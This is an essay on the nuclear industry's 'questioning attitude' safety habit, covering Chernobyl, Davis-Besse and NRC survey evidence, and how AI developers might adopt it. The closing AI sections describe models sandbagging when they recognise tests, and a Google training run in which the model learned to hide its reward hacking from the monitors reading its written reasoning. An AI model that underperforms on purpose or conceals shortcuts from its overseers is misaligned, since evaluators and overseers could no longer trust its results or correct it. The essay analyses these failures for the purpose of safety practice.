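# The questioning attitude: a nuclear safety habit and its use in AI companies

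## What a questioning attitude is and how nuclear workers practise it

A questioning attitude is a habit that the nuclear industry expects of everyone whose work affects safety. Before and during a task, they check that they understand it, ask what could go wrong, and stop when something does not fit. The habit is part of safety culture, the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its people that give safety issues the attention their significance warrants. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set out both ideas in the years after the Chernobyl accident. Two American bodies later adopted them: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear activities, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the safety body that the US industry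 founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. More recently, people concerned about advanced AI have proposed that the companies building it adopt the habit too.

### From Chernobyl to a working definition

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of whether a turbine that had lost its steam could, while spinning down, power essential equipment until the standby diesel generators started. Soviet experts presented their account of the accident in Vienna that August, and INSAG wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) the following week. INSAG noted that the test procedures had come from electrical rather than nuclear specialists. People at the plant seem to have presumed that an electrical test could not affect the reactor, and so gave the test's safety little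 thought. The report introduced the term "nuclear safety culture", which INSAG concluded a plant needs as well as properly reviewed procedures.

The 1986 account put much of the blame on operators who broke rules. INSAG revised it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after two Soviet commissions had re-examined the accident. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts of thermal power, or running all eight main coolant pumps at once, and INSAG now gave more weight to the reactor's design. But it kept one criticism of the operators. The test procedure called for 700 megawatts, but the operators could not get the reactor back up to that level and began the test at 200. INSAG wrote that they "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot to match their view of the conditions.

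Between those two reports, INSAG worked out what had been missing. Its *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1988) named "an inherently questioning attitude" as one element of safety culture, alongside the prevention of complacency. It didn't explain what such an attitude looked like in daily work, and readers asked for more. INSAG responded with the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which went into detail because INSAG expected everyone in the industry to react with "But this is what we do already".

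INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". It divided safety culture into the framework that management builds and the way individuals respond to it. The framework includes a published safety policy, clear responsibilities, enough staff and money, training, audits, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. INSAG described a good individual response as a combination of a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication.

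### The eleven questions

INSAG listed eleven questions for people to ask before starting any safety-related task. The questions are so simple that they seem obvious.

The first four questions on the list establish whether a person is ready to begin. The first is "Do I understand the task?", and the others cover the person's responsibilities, how those relate to safety, and whether he or she knows enough to proceed. The safety question is probably the easiest to skip. A technician may know how to recalibrate a sensor without knowing which shutdown system relies on its reading. INSAG wanted training to cover why a duty matters as well as how to perform it.

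The next questions on the list cover other people's responsibilities, any unusual circumstances, and whether the person needs assistance. Asking who does what reveals gaps, such as a valve that two teams each believe the other has closed. Asking about unusual circumstances matters because they can change from day to day even when the job stays the same, and they are often the reason to get help.

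The eighth question is "What can go wrong?" and the ninth is what the consequences of a failure or error could be. INSAG was sensible to separate these, because how often a fault occurs doesn't determine how much harm it can do. The last two questions are what would prevent failures and "What do I do if a fault occurs?" Considering the last one beforehand lets workers plan for when prevention fails, instead of starting to plan in the middle of a fault.

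Workers could not go through all these questions before every small action, and INSAG did not ask them to. In routine tasks that a person is fully trained for, "question and answer will be automatic to a large extent". Training has already supplied the answers, and the worker mainly has to notice when one of them no longer holds. When a task includes something new, the worker has no ready answers and has to think deliberately. For new and unusual tasks with important safety content, INSAG expected written procedures to settle the questions beforehand.

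The weakness here is that someone who has done a job many times without trouble can become complacent, treating past success as proof that nothing is wrong now. Later guidance is stricter about this. In the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), INSAG wanted plants to require every person or team to stop and review safety before starting a piece of work. The NRC's *Safety Culture Trait Talk*, a leaflet of December 2014, goes further and calls for a thorough review of the work site and the planned activity every time, regardless of how the work went before.

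Industry has developed short routines that give workers time for this questioning. One is STAR, for "stop, think, act, review". Sedaoui (2016), in *Our thoughts on safety culture*, lists others, such as pre-job briefings, one-minute stops and self-checks. Sedaoui, a consultant at the French industrial safety institute Icsi, wants people to check their own condition first. A worker who has slept badly has reason to slow down, widen the safety margins, ask for help or hand the job to someone else. Sedaoui also wants workers to question colleagues, including more experienced ones and recognised experts.

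The two companion habits are meant to prevent a worker from asking all eleven questions and then carrying on regardless. INSAG's rigorous and prudent approach means following procedures, taking deliberate care and avoiding shortcuts. It also means stopping to think if a problem arises and seeking help if needed. Communication means getting information from others, passing it on, and documenting the results of work, whether routine or unusual. If the technician with the sensor cannot say what a fault would do, the prudent approach is to pause and call someone who knows the shutdown system. The technician then writes down the answer so that the next shift has it. When INSAG expanded its list to nineteen questions for the shop floor in the IAEA's 2002 guidance, it included questions about these habits, asking workers whether they were taking shortcuts and whether they had reported the last problem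 they saw.

### What the American bodies added

INPO had the idea well before the NRC made it policy. In November 2004, INPO issued eight principles that it had written in response to the discovery of serious damage to a reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The sixth was "A questioning attitude is cultivated." The NRC has listed these principles alongside its own terms.

The NRC added a questioning attitude as the ninth trait on its list for a positive safety culture. (A trait, in American nuclear usage, is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that puts safety first.) A workshop in February 2010 had agreed on eight traits, but NRC staff then decided that the list needed something about complacency. Some months later, an INPO study found strong support for "Questioning Attitude" among people who worked at operating plants, and the staff saw it as a way to fill the gap. Public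 responses were mixed when the NRC asked about complacency, but the agency included the trait. In the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), it means that individuals avoid complacency and "continuously challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to error or inappropriate action. The statement sets out an expectation that the NRC cannot enforce, and the agency did not write the traits for use in inspections. The NRC's page for its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, last reviewed in December 2025, still lists all nine traits.

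INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) has almost the same sentence with two words added, so that people now challenge "existing conditions, assumptions, anomalies, and activities". The additions are worth having. A worker can see a condition, such as a leaking pipe, and can watch an activity. An assumption stays invisible until somebody states it, and the belief that the Chernobyl test was purely electrical was an assumption of exactly this sort. An anomaly, a reading or result that does not match what people expected, is visible enough, but it is easy to explain away. INPO also spelled the trait out in four attributes, and the NRC's leaflet gives examples of each:

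- "Nuclear is Recognized as Special and Unique" asks people to understand that complex technologies can fail in unpredictable ways. Senior managers, for instance, ask probing questions about what an anomaly implies.
- "Challenge the Unknown" asks people to stop when conditions are uncertain, and to evaluate and manage the risks before going on. When an instrument shows something abnormal, they investigate before concluding that the instrument is broken.
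- "Challenge Assumptions" asks people to offer opposing views when they believe something is not correct, and leaders to invite such views.
- "Avoid Complacency" asks people to plan for mistakes and hidden faults even while they expect success. They verify that a procedure's prerequisites hold, where a hurried worker might judge from the general look of the site.

### Who has to prove what

INPO addressed what to do while a question is still open under a separate trait, decision-making, through an attribute called conservative bias. Workers must show that an action is safe before proceeding, rather than show that it is unsafe in order to stop. If somebody has asked whether a pump is safe to restart and nobody knows yet, the pump stays off, even if the restart is scheduled for noon. The NRC's nine traits had not included decision-making. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language*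 (2014), panellists from the NRC, the industry and the public judged it equally important and added it as a tenth trait at a workshop in December 2011.

Conservative bias puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue work. Where work continues by default, a technician with a worry has to build a case for stopping, perhaps against colleagues who know more and are in a hurry. INPO also wants operators to have the authority to put the plant in a safe condition when they face something unexpected or uncertain. The doubt does have to be reasonable. In 2002 INSAG advised praising employees who stop work, or refuse to approve a modification, because of "a reasonable doubt about the safety implications".

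Stopping work reduces production, and many stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Sedaoui borrows an example from David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University. An operator halts work because he is unsure whether a process is safe, and the company checks and finds nothing wrong. The question is how the company will respond the next time someone asks to stop. If managers count the first stop as lost production, workers will learn to keep their doubts to themselves, so Sedaoui advises managers never to punish anyone for raising a doubt that proves unfounded.

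Conservative bias also works only if engineers have designed the plant with a safe state and operators know how to reach it. For a reactor, this normally means shutting down. But by 1992 the IAEA's advisers thought that at Chernobyl, inserting the control and safety rods to stop the reaction had most likely made the power surge worse, because of a flaw in the rods' design. The flaw had been found at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

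### One treatment from start to finish

The NRC's leaflet gives a fictional example from a hospital that uses a form of brachytherapy. A machine moves a small, highly radioactive source (here iridium-192) to a series of planned points at or near a tumour and keeps it at each one for a planned time. If the distance between points, called the step size, is wrong, the radiation goes to the wrong tissue.

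Just before the treatment, the hospital had replaced the source and upgraded the software. Both changes were answers to INSAG's question about unusual circumstances. The medical physicist tried to transfer the patient's treatment plan electronically from the planning system to the treatment system and got an error message. Staff tried several more times and failed. The physicist then typed the plan in by hand.

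The error message was an anomaly, and he found a way past it without finding out what it meant. It is easy to sympathise with him, because a patient was waiting and typing in the times let him carry on. The upgraded software had a bug that reset the step size to a default value as he entered the times. He did not notice, and he did not check the system's settings before treatment. Nobody carried out the independent review of the plan that the hospital's own procedure required. The patient received too little radiation at the treatment site, and tissue outside it received a dose.

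With a questioning attitude, the physicist stops at the error message because it is an unexpected condition. He tells his supervisor and consults someone who knows the equipment, as the NRC advises. Under conservative bias, the treatment waits until somebody has shown that the machine holds the right plan. To check this, someone compares the console settings, including the step size, with the plan, and a colleague then reviews the plan independently. Finally, the hospital reports the fault because other hospitals may be running the same software.

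The case is weak evidence. NRC staff made it up to teach the trait, according to the leaflet's notes on sources. It also does not isolate the effect of questioning, because the hospital broke its own rule about independent review, and following that rule might have caught the error just as well.

### Following a procedure and doubting it

Nuclear workers rely on written procedures. INPO expects individuals to follow them, and INSAG wanted staff to do so even when quicker methods were available. But INSAG also held that good practices are not sufficient "if applied mechanically", and Sedaoui wants companies to combat "the illusion that procedures and processes ensure safety".

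The guidance resolves most of the conflict by letting workers doubt a procedure at any time but not depart from it on their own. If a procedure is unclear, or nobody can perform it as written, the NRC expects people to stop work until someone has resolved the issue. INSAG drew the same rule from Chernobyl. Staff should follow test procedures strictly, and if the procedures turn out to be defective, they should halt the test while any change goes through "a carefully preplanned process" of evaluation. Workers may not improvise, which is what the Chernobyl staff did when they could not reach 700 megawatts.

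INSAG was also strict because, as it explained in the IAEA's 2002 guidance, people who get used to working around minor requirements soon stop treating the vital ones as sacrosanct. It said managers should help prevent this by writing procedures with the people who will use them, keeping the procedures simple, and explaining the reason for each requirement. Workers who know why a step exists are more likely to follow it and better able to notice when it no longer makes sense.

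A wrong procedure is harder to catch when it is clear and possible to carry out, because the worker has no obvious reason to stop. At Chernobyl the operators disabled the emergency core cooling system, and the IAEA's 1992 review found that the test schedule had required this and that the chief engineer had approved it. They also disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as normal procedures required at low power. INSAG doubted that either step changed the outcome, but it remarked that disabling protection had been treated "rather lightly", both in the procedures and by the operators.

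To object, an operator would have had to challenge an approved instruction and know more than anyone had taught him. The operators seem not to have known how strongly the position of the control rods affected the reactor's stability. Asking "Do I have the necessary knowledge to proceed?" does little to help someone who can't tell what knowledge is missing. INSAG therefore found safety culture lacking throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated reactors, not only at the Chernobyl plant.

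## How to tell whether an organisation has the habit, and what it achieves

Managers at almost any nuclear plant will say that their staff question things, as INSAG predicted. The habit is hard to assess partly because people who have lost it are the least likely to notice. In the IAEA's 1991 guidance, INSAG accepted that attitudes are intangible, but argued that they have tangible effects from which an assessor can infer them.

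INSAG supplied a long list of questions for judging whether an organisation has the habit. Some are easy to answer with a reassuring yes, such as whether control room staff are watchful at all times. The better ones require specific answers. Can maintenance staff list recent violations of the plant's operating limits, and explain what anyone did to prevent a repeat? Can managers name a promotion that depended on somebody's attitude to safety? What would an operator do if he thought a step in a written procedure was a mistake?

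INSAG meant these questions for self-examination, not as a yes/no checklist. But self-examination depends on the habit it is supposed to test, so a complacent management team can go through the whole list and end up reassured.

### What an outsider can see

The NRC sends its own assessors to plants whose performance has fallen badly. Its April 2025 procedure requires at least two assessors to examine each trait independently, using at least two methods. If a trait looks weak both in one assessor's interviews and in meetings that a colleague watched, the finding is less likely to be just one person's impression.

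To assess the questioning attitude, assessors sit in on meetings, job preparation and the work itself. They use a checklist to record whether anyone challenged the assumptions of the person leading the activity, and whether the group discussed the risks and the "abort criteria", the conditions for stopping work. They also record whether anyone raised a concern about going ahead and whether the group dealt with it before starting. This last item is probably the most informative, because it links a question to a decision. The others are ambiguous. If nobody challenges anything in a meeting, the group may be complacent or the plan may be good, and people are likely to behave better with a regulator in the room.

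Through interviews, assessors can learn about events they did not see. The NRC suggests asking workers to describe an occasion in the past year when a supervisor stopped or delayed work over a safety concern. It also suggests asking whether they have ever turned down overtime because they were too tired to work safely, and how the supervisor responded. Asking about specific events is useful because many people can recite a policy on stopping work without ever having seen anyone apply it.

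### Surveys and unspoken assumptions

A questionnaire reaches far more people than interviews do, and it can be anonymous, so a technician who would keep quiet in front of colleagues may still respond. But the NRC does not survey plant staff in its own assessments. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), an internal NRC study, reports that the agency's commissioners ruled this out in 2004 and told the agency's staff to rely on inspectors' observations and other existing indicators. The NRC does review surveys that plant owners commission, but it warns in its guidance that questionnaires are poor at exploring ambiguous issues and that managers "can be strongly influenced by statistics".

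Edgar Schein, who studied organisational culture at MIT, had a more basic objection to surveys. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), he defined a culture as the assumptions that a group has learned from its own history and now takes for granted. Surveys mostly record how employees feel about their organisation, so they miss assumptions that nobody thinks to state.

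Schein preferred to interview groups. He described a colleague who asks front-line workers what the important rules in their work are, whether it is ever all right to break them, and if so, why. The answer to the last question reveals the underlying assumption. In one New York case, operators working in manholes on hot days took off their safety glasses because the lenses steamed up and they couldn't see. A survey asking whether they valued eye protection would probably have missed this. To assess the questioning attitude, an interviewer could similarly ask operators when it is all right to carry on despite a doubt, and why.

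He also doubted that a plant has one safety culture to measure. Executives attend to finances, engineers want to design out human error, and operators cope with the surprises that remain, so each group has its own idea of what safety requires. He found lists of safety culture principles "too general to help me or motivate me". The lists have since converged. The IAEA's harmonised safety culture model and the American model each have ten traits, including a questioning attitude.

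Schein was right that an organisation can score well on a survey while its workers routinely break rules. But his evidence was a handful of cases, and he offered no test of whether group interviews predict trouble better than questionnaires do. Workers may also hide things from each other in a group interview. The NRC seems right to insist on several methods, since anonymous questionnaires and interviews with follow-up questions each reveal something the other misses.

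### Davis-Besse and the problem of hindsight

An assessor can also start from something that went wrong and trace it to a missing trait. The standard American example is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In early 2002, workers there discovered that boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the coolant.

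The signs had been building up for years. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid, and by the refuelling shutdown of 2000 some of these were rust-coloured. Flanged joints above the lid had leaked before, so staff blamed the flanges and restarted the reactor without removing all the acid. Workers also cleaned boric acid off the coolers that circulate air around the reactor, and changed the radiation monitors' filters more often when fine rust clogged them.

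Each response dealt with the nuisance without addressing its cause. A leaking flange could explain the acid but not the iron. The right question was which steel was rusting, and answering it meant cleaning the lid and looking at the bare metal.

The NRC recorded in 2014 that investigators had found weaknesses in safety culture to be a root cause, and McKenna notes that the agency's lessons-learned task force pointed to the lack of a questioning attitude. The task force also criticised the NRC, whose inspections had missed existing problems with how the plant handled employees' concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC* reports that the owner had replaced the lid and finished other repairs by late 2003, but the NRC still withheld permission to restart until the plant's safety culture improved.

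Deference can suppress questions too. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the chairman of the Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry, blamed a reluctance to question authority that he considered ingrained in Japanese culture. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Academies, 2014) also concluded that the lack of a strong safety culture had contributed to the accident. Kurokawa's national explanation is doubtful, though. Schein warned against stereotypes of this kind, and thought that Tokyo Electric, which ran Fukushima, clearly handled safety differently from other Japanese plants, a difference that a trait shared by the whole country can't explain.

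An obvious objection to all such findings is that an investigator who already knows where the hole was can pick out the few signs that pointed to it from thousands that led nowhere. Somebody failed to pursue each of those few signs, so the investigator can always name a missing questioning attitude as a cause.

The NRC sorts reactors into five columns by how much oversight they need, and McKenna counts five plants that have fallen as far as the fourth column since 2006. Assessors found weaknesses in several safety culture traits at all five. At some of them the decline had looked sudden, and the warning signs became apparent only "in hindsight". Unless assessors examine untroubled plants just as closely, they can't know how often those plants have the same weaknesses.

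The hindsight objection applies less to Davis-Besse than to most cases. The staff knew about the rust at the time, because they were changing filters to cope with it. Their explanation was incomplete even on the facts they had, so it is fair to say they should have questioned it. But the case doesn't show that plants with more questioning have fewer accidents. Showing that would require measuring the habit first and then seeing what happens.

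### The 2010 survey

Evidence linking safety culture to safe operation in nuclear plants used to be thin. A review that the NRC published in 2002 found more evidence of the link in chemical plants. INPO then surveyed staff across the US nuclear industry between June and August 2010 and shared the data with the NRC, which released its *Independent Evaluation of INPO's Nuclear Safety Culture Survey and Construct Validation Study* in 2012. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the fullest published analysis. Koves worked at INPO and the other two at the NRC.

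INPO invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers, of whom 48% responded. That gave 2,876 usable questionnaires from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants, with an average of 46 people per site. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Morrow and colleagues cut the original 110 statements to 60 and used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, to sort them into nine factors:

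- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
- safety communication
- personal responsibility for safety
- priority given to safety
- training quality

The questioning attitude factor consisted of six statements. The published example, "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety", is more about reporting than doubting.

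The researchers then compared each site's average scores with eleven performance measures, once for 2010 and once for 2011. A negative correlation means sites with higher scores had fewer problems. These are the results for the questioning attitude, with an asterisk marking statistically significant correlations.

| Measure of performance | Where the figure comes from | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
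| Safety allegations made to the NRC | Site personnel | −0.41* | −0.48* |
| Inspection findings tagged with a culture weakness | NRC inspectors | −0.47* | −0.19 |
| Tagged findings on human performance | NRC inspectors | −0.40* | −0.15 |
| Tagged findings on identifying and fixing problems | NRC inspectors | −0.37* | −0.19 |
| Recurring weaknesses the NRC thought the plant was not fixing | NRC staff | −0.38* | −0.23 |
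| Level of NRC oversight | Inspections and plant data | −0.17 | −0.26* |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | Plant data | −0.29* | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | Plant data | −0.26* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | Plant data | −0.28* | −0.19 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | Plant data | −0.19 | −0.29* |
| Staff injury rate | Plant data | −0.11 | −0.33* |

All 22 correlations are in the expected direction and 14 are significant, when chance alone would produce about one significant result. Morrow and colleagues singled out the link with allegations as the most consistent, and suggested that people take concerns to the NRC when they have less confidence in the plant's own process. This is plausible, but it means the strongest result compares two opinions from the same workforce. Staff who say in a survey that colleagues don't report problems are presumably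 also the most inclined to complain to the regulator.

The survey scores correlated strongly with inspectors' findings in 2010 and less strongly in 2011. The survey took place in mid-2010, so some of that year's findings came before it, and a bad inspection may have lowered the scores. The plant data are more encouraging because shutdowns, impurities, lost production and injuries all correlated with the scores at least as strongly in 2011 as in 2010, and these measures depend less on anyone's opinion of the culture.

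Crediting the questioning attitude in particular is much harder, because sites that scored well on it scored well on nearly everything else. Its correlation with management commitment was 0.83. Morrow and colleagues tried to separate the factors by entering all nine into one regression, which estimates the contribution of each while holding the others constant. The questioning attitude had the largest standardised coefficients for allegations, at −1.11 in 2010 and −0.75 in 2011. It was also significant in 2010 for all tagged findings (−0.67), findings on human performance (−0.82) and recurring weaknesses (−0.91), but not for any of these in 2011. Its only significant coefficient among the measures from plant data was for the 2011 injury rate (−0.54).

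These figures may mislead, because when factors overlap this much, a regression can give them extreme coefficients in opposite directions. In the same analysis, sites where staff thought safety took priority had *more* allegations, other things being equal, but putting safety first probably doesn't cause allegations.

The sample of 63 sites is also small, so a correlation of −0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.51. The published figures imply that only 3% to 4% of the variation in individual answers about questioning was between sites, and the rest was among people at the same site. That fits Schein's doubts about a single plant-wide culture, though some of the variation within sites will be ordinary noise, which tends to weaken correlations.

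Most importantly, the study was observational. A competent, well-funded owner might produce good training, clean pipes and satisfied survey respondents all at once. The one-year lag helps only a little, because a plant with problems in 2010 was likely to have some in 2011 anyway, and the regressions did not adjust for earlier performance. Morrow and colleagues said that their data could not establish cause.

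### Other evidence on prediction

Research outside nuclear power has found similar results. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke on safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of how much their organisation values safety. The average correlation between a better climate and fewer accidents was 0.22 across 25 studies of past accidents and 0.35 across six that tracked later accidents. If the link arose only because accidents led people to rate the climate lower, one would expect the studies of past accidents to show the stronger correlation. However, only six studies tracked later accidents, and they measured climate as a whole rather than questioning.

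The more recent nuclear evidence is McKenna's review, which covers 2007 to 2021. Since 2006, NRC inspectors have tagged their findings with the aspect of safety culture that contributed most. Among plants on the lightest level of oversight, 42% of those with 14 or more human performance tags in a year needed closer oversight the next year, compared with 18% of the others. For plants with six or more tags for identifying and fixing problems, the figure was 43%, compared with 17% of the others.

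This partly answers the hindsight objection, because inspectors assigned the tags before the decline. But inspectors tag about 80% of minor findings every year, so plants with many tags are mostly those with many findings, which we would expect to get into more trouble anyway. The tags may therefore add little information about culture. More than half of the plants over each threshold did not decline.

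Knowing about a weakness has not reliably led anyone to fix it. An NRC review in 2014 found no correlation between its formal warnings about recurring weaknesses and plants' later standing, and some owners received warnings for several cycles without taking meaningful action. McKenna judged the programme better at reacting to decline than at preventing it. None of the plants that went through a full NRC culture assessment after falling to the fourth column has slipped back to the third or fourth, but this is weak evidence because there were only five such plants, and two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, have since closed.

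Together, the studies make it likely that plants where staff report more questioning run somewhat better. They are much weaker evidence that a plant would become safer by raising its questioning score and changing nothing else.

### When caution goes unquestioned

Nearly all of this work is about detecting too little caution. In 2026 the UK government criticised its nuclear sector for the opposite failure, citing risk aversion, proceduralism and a reluctance to challenge established ways of working. If nobody in such an organisation can explain what a requirement is for, its staff have stopped asking questions, as had the people at Davis-Besse who kept changing the filters. The organisation may still look very safe to an assessor, because its staff follow every procedure and stop often.

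INSAG saw this risk in 1991. It wanted regulators to avoid stifling innovation by insisting on old approaches, and one of its questions for them was about the record of delays and lost production caused by unclear requirements or slow decisions. The 2010 survey provides weak evidence that questioning itself is not the cause. The sites that scored highest lost less production to unplanned events in 2011, whereas they should have lost more if questioning led to constant needless stops. However, that measure covers only reactors already running, so it would miss a new plant that takes years longer to build because nobody dares to drop a redundant review.

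To catch both failures, an assessor would need to ask whether anyone raised a concern about proceeding and whether anyone questioned a precaution that no longer served a purpose. The NRC's observation checklist for the questioning attitude has an item only for the first question.

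## Asking the same questions in AI development work

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes bringing the questioning attitude to AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose models. The proposal takes up one paragraph in a chapter on how organisations cause accidents. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside all worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

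Their wording is nearly the same as the NRC's. Individuals "continuously challenge current conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to errors or inappropriate actions. They left out the NRC's instruction to avoid complacency and, unlike INPO, did not list assumptions and anomalies among the things to challenge. But they gave their own reason for the habit, that it encourages curiosity and diversity of thought where everyone might otherwise share the same assumptions.

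Hendrycks and colleagues argued that questioning the reactor's safety during the Chernobyl test might have prevented the explosion. This is only partly convincing. An operator who looked for unusual circumstances would have found that the power was far below the planned level and the test was running many hours late. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay to nearby factories, which needed the electricity to meet end-of-quarter quotas. But the operators could hardly have discovered the flaw in the control rods by asking themselves questions. This problem is worse in AI because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands the inner workings of a large model.

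Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend a security mindset, a term from computer security, which they say goes beyond a questioning attitude. In addition to looking for things that do not fit, as someone with a questioning attitude does, a person with a security mindset works out how an attacker could deliberately make the system fail and plans for the worst case instead of the average one. They do not conclude that a system is safe just because a short brainstorming session turned up no hazards.

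AI developers probably need to look for discrepancies and also ask how a dangerous model would go about passing a test. Unlike a valve, a model might behave differently because someone is testing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", meaning that a model recognises a test and does worse than it could. A tester who only looks for discrepancies may miss this, because the results can look normal.

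### What INSAG asked of researchers

Most nuclear workers run a machine that somebody else designed, whereas the staff of an AI developer mostly do research and engineering. In the IAEA's 1991 guidance, INSAG also addressed research organisations. It wanted them to follow work around the world that might affect the conclusions of a safety analysis, and to report it promptly to the people accountable for safety. Researchers were to identify the limitations of their results and watch for anyone misusing or misinterpreting them.

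INSAG's questions for researchers are more specific. INSAG asks whether they know how others use their data, especially for conditions outside the range of their experiments, and whether they can report new information that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis. It also asks, "What is the appeal route if the first level of notification is ineffective?"

These questions apply to AI development with hardly any change. Suppose a team tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the developer then trains the model further and connects it to new tools. Anyone who relies on the old score is extrapolating beyond what was tested. The testers are the most likely to know this, but they can object only if they hear how others are using their result.

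INSAG also wanted a systematic, independent examination of special activities at a plant, such as tests and modifications with safety implications. Tests and modifications are exceptions to a plant's normal operation but make up nearly all of an AI developer's work, so a developer would have to apply this rule almost every day.

### The eleven questions, translated

INSAG's questions for individuals need more adapting. The table shows one possible way to adapt them to three kinds of work: a training run, in which engineers adjust a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others; a test for dangerous abilities or behaviour; and the decision to release the model.

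| What INSAG's question concerns | Training run | Safety test | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | What behaviour are we actually rewarding? | Which danger should this test detect? | What will users be able to do? |
| My responsibilities | Which readings am I watching? | Do I judge the result or only produce it? | What am I vouching for? |
| Their bearing on safety | Which later checks rely on my settings? | Which decision will rest on this score? | Would anyone later catch my mistake? |
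| My knowledge | Have I seen this reward work on a smaller model? | Would I recognise a failure here? | Have I read the bad results or just the summary? |
| Other people's responsibilities | Who is watching overnight? | Who checks the grading? | Who can withdraw the model? |
| Unusual circumstances | What have we changed since the last run? | Could the model tell this was a test? | Are we releasing the version we tested? |
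| Assistance | Who knows this code better? | Do we need a biologist or a hacker? | Should outsiders test it first? |
| What can go wrong | Could the model score well without doing the task? | Could a dangerous model pass? | Could users get round the safeguards? |
| Consequences | Would later models inherit the fault? | What would a false pass lead us to approve? | Could we undo the harm? |
| Prevention | Can we try a short run first? | Can we check the result by another method? | Can we start with a few users? |
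| Response to a fault | At what reading do we halt? | Who needs to know today? | How fast can we shut off access? |

One clear reason to stop a training run is that the outputs are getting worse while the score improves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI where researchers were trying to train a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training encouraged what they had meant to discourage. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. Nobody halted the run, though anyone who had read a few samples would have noticed the problem.

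The engineer on watch should be the one to stop such a run, so somebody has to be on watch. Stopping should also be fairly easy to justify, because engineers normally save copies of a model during training and can resume from one of them. That makes a paused run about as close as AI development comes to a reactor's safe shutdown.

A safety test result is suspicious if a new model does much worse at a dangerous task than its weaker predecessor. The safety training may have worked, but the model may instead have recognised the test, or the grading software may have broken. The tester can refuse to report a pass until someone has read the record of what the model did.

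Before a release, the anomaly might be that the version about to go out differs from the one the testers examined. Hendrycks and colleagues want a chief risk officer to review decisions to train models or expand their use, so this officer could hold the release. They also tell a fictional story in which the officer asks for a delay and the chief executive replies that the last warning "turned out to be fine", which is complacency in the sense used in nuclear safety. Complacency is more dangerous at this stage than during training. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't return to a safe state if outsiders have obtained copies.

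### A training run at Google

A small training run at Google shows how a figure can be falsely reassuring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

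Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's report. There are three, and each measures something different:

- The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, relative to where it began.
- Characteristics of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, again relative to where they began.
- At the beginning, 11.2% of reward hacks happened silently, meaning that the model did not mention them in its reasoning. By the end the share was 36.4%.

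The last figure, 36.4%, is a share of the hacks, not of all the tasks.

An engineer who saw only the first figure, a 61% fall in talk of shortcuts, could easily conclude that the penalty for taking them had worked. Asking "What can go wrong?" about the measurement as well as the model would expose this as misleading. If training penalises a model for what it writes about shortcuts, it may learn to stop writing about them but keep taking them. The 61% fall is as consistent with that explanation as with a real drop in shortcuts.

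To tell the two apart, the engineer has to look at the solutions, which the penalty did not act on directly. They showed more signs of hacking than before. Similarly, the Davis-Besse staff could have looked at the bare metal instead of changing the filters.

As a rough estimate, if there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by the same 26% as their typical characteristics, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to about 46, while hacks the model mentions would fall from about 89 to 80, a drop of only a tenth, even though hacking terms dropped by 61%. Presumably the model wrote less about each hack, or less about shortcuts that it considered and did not take. The assumption about growth may be wrong, since Google measured characteristics of solutions and did not say that hacks grew in proportion. Even so, a count of suspicious words was clearly a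 poor guide to how much the model was cheating.

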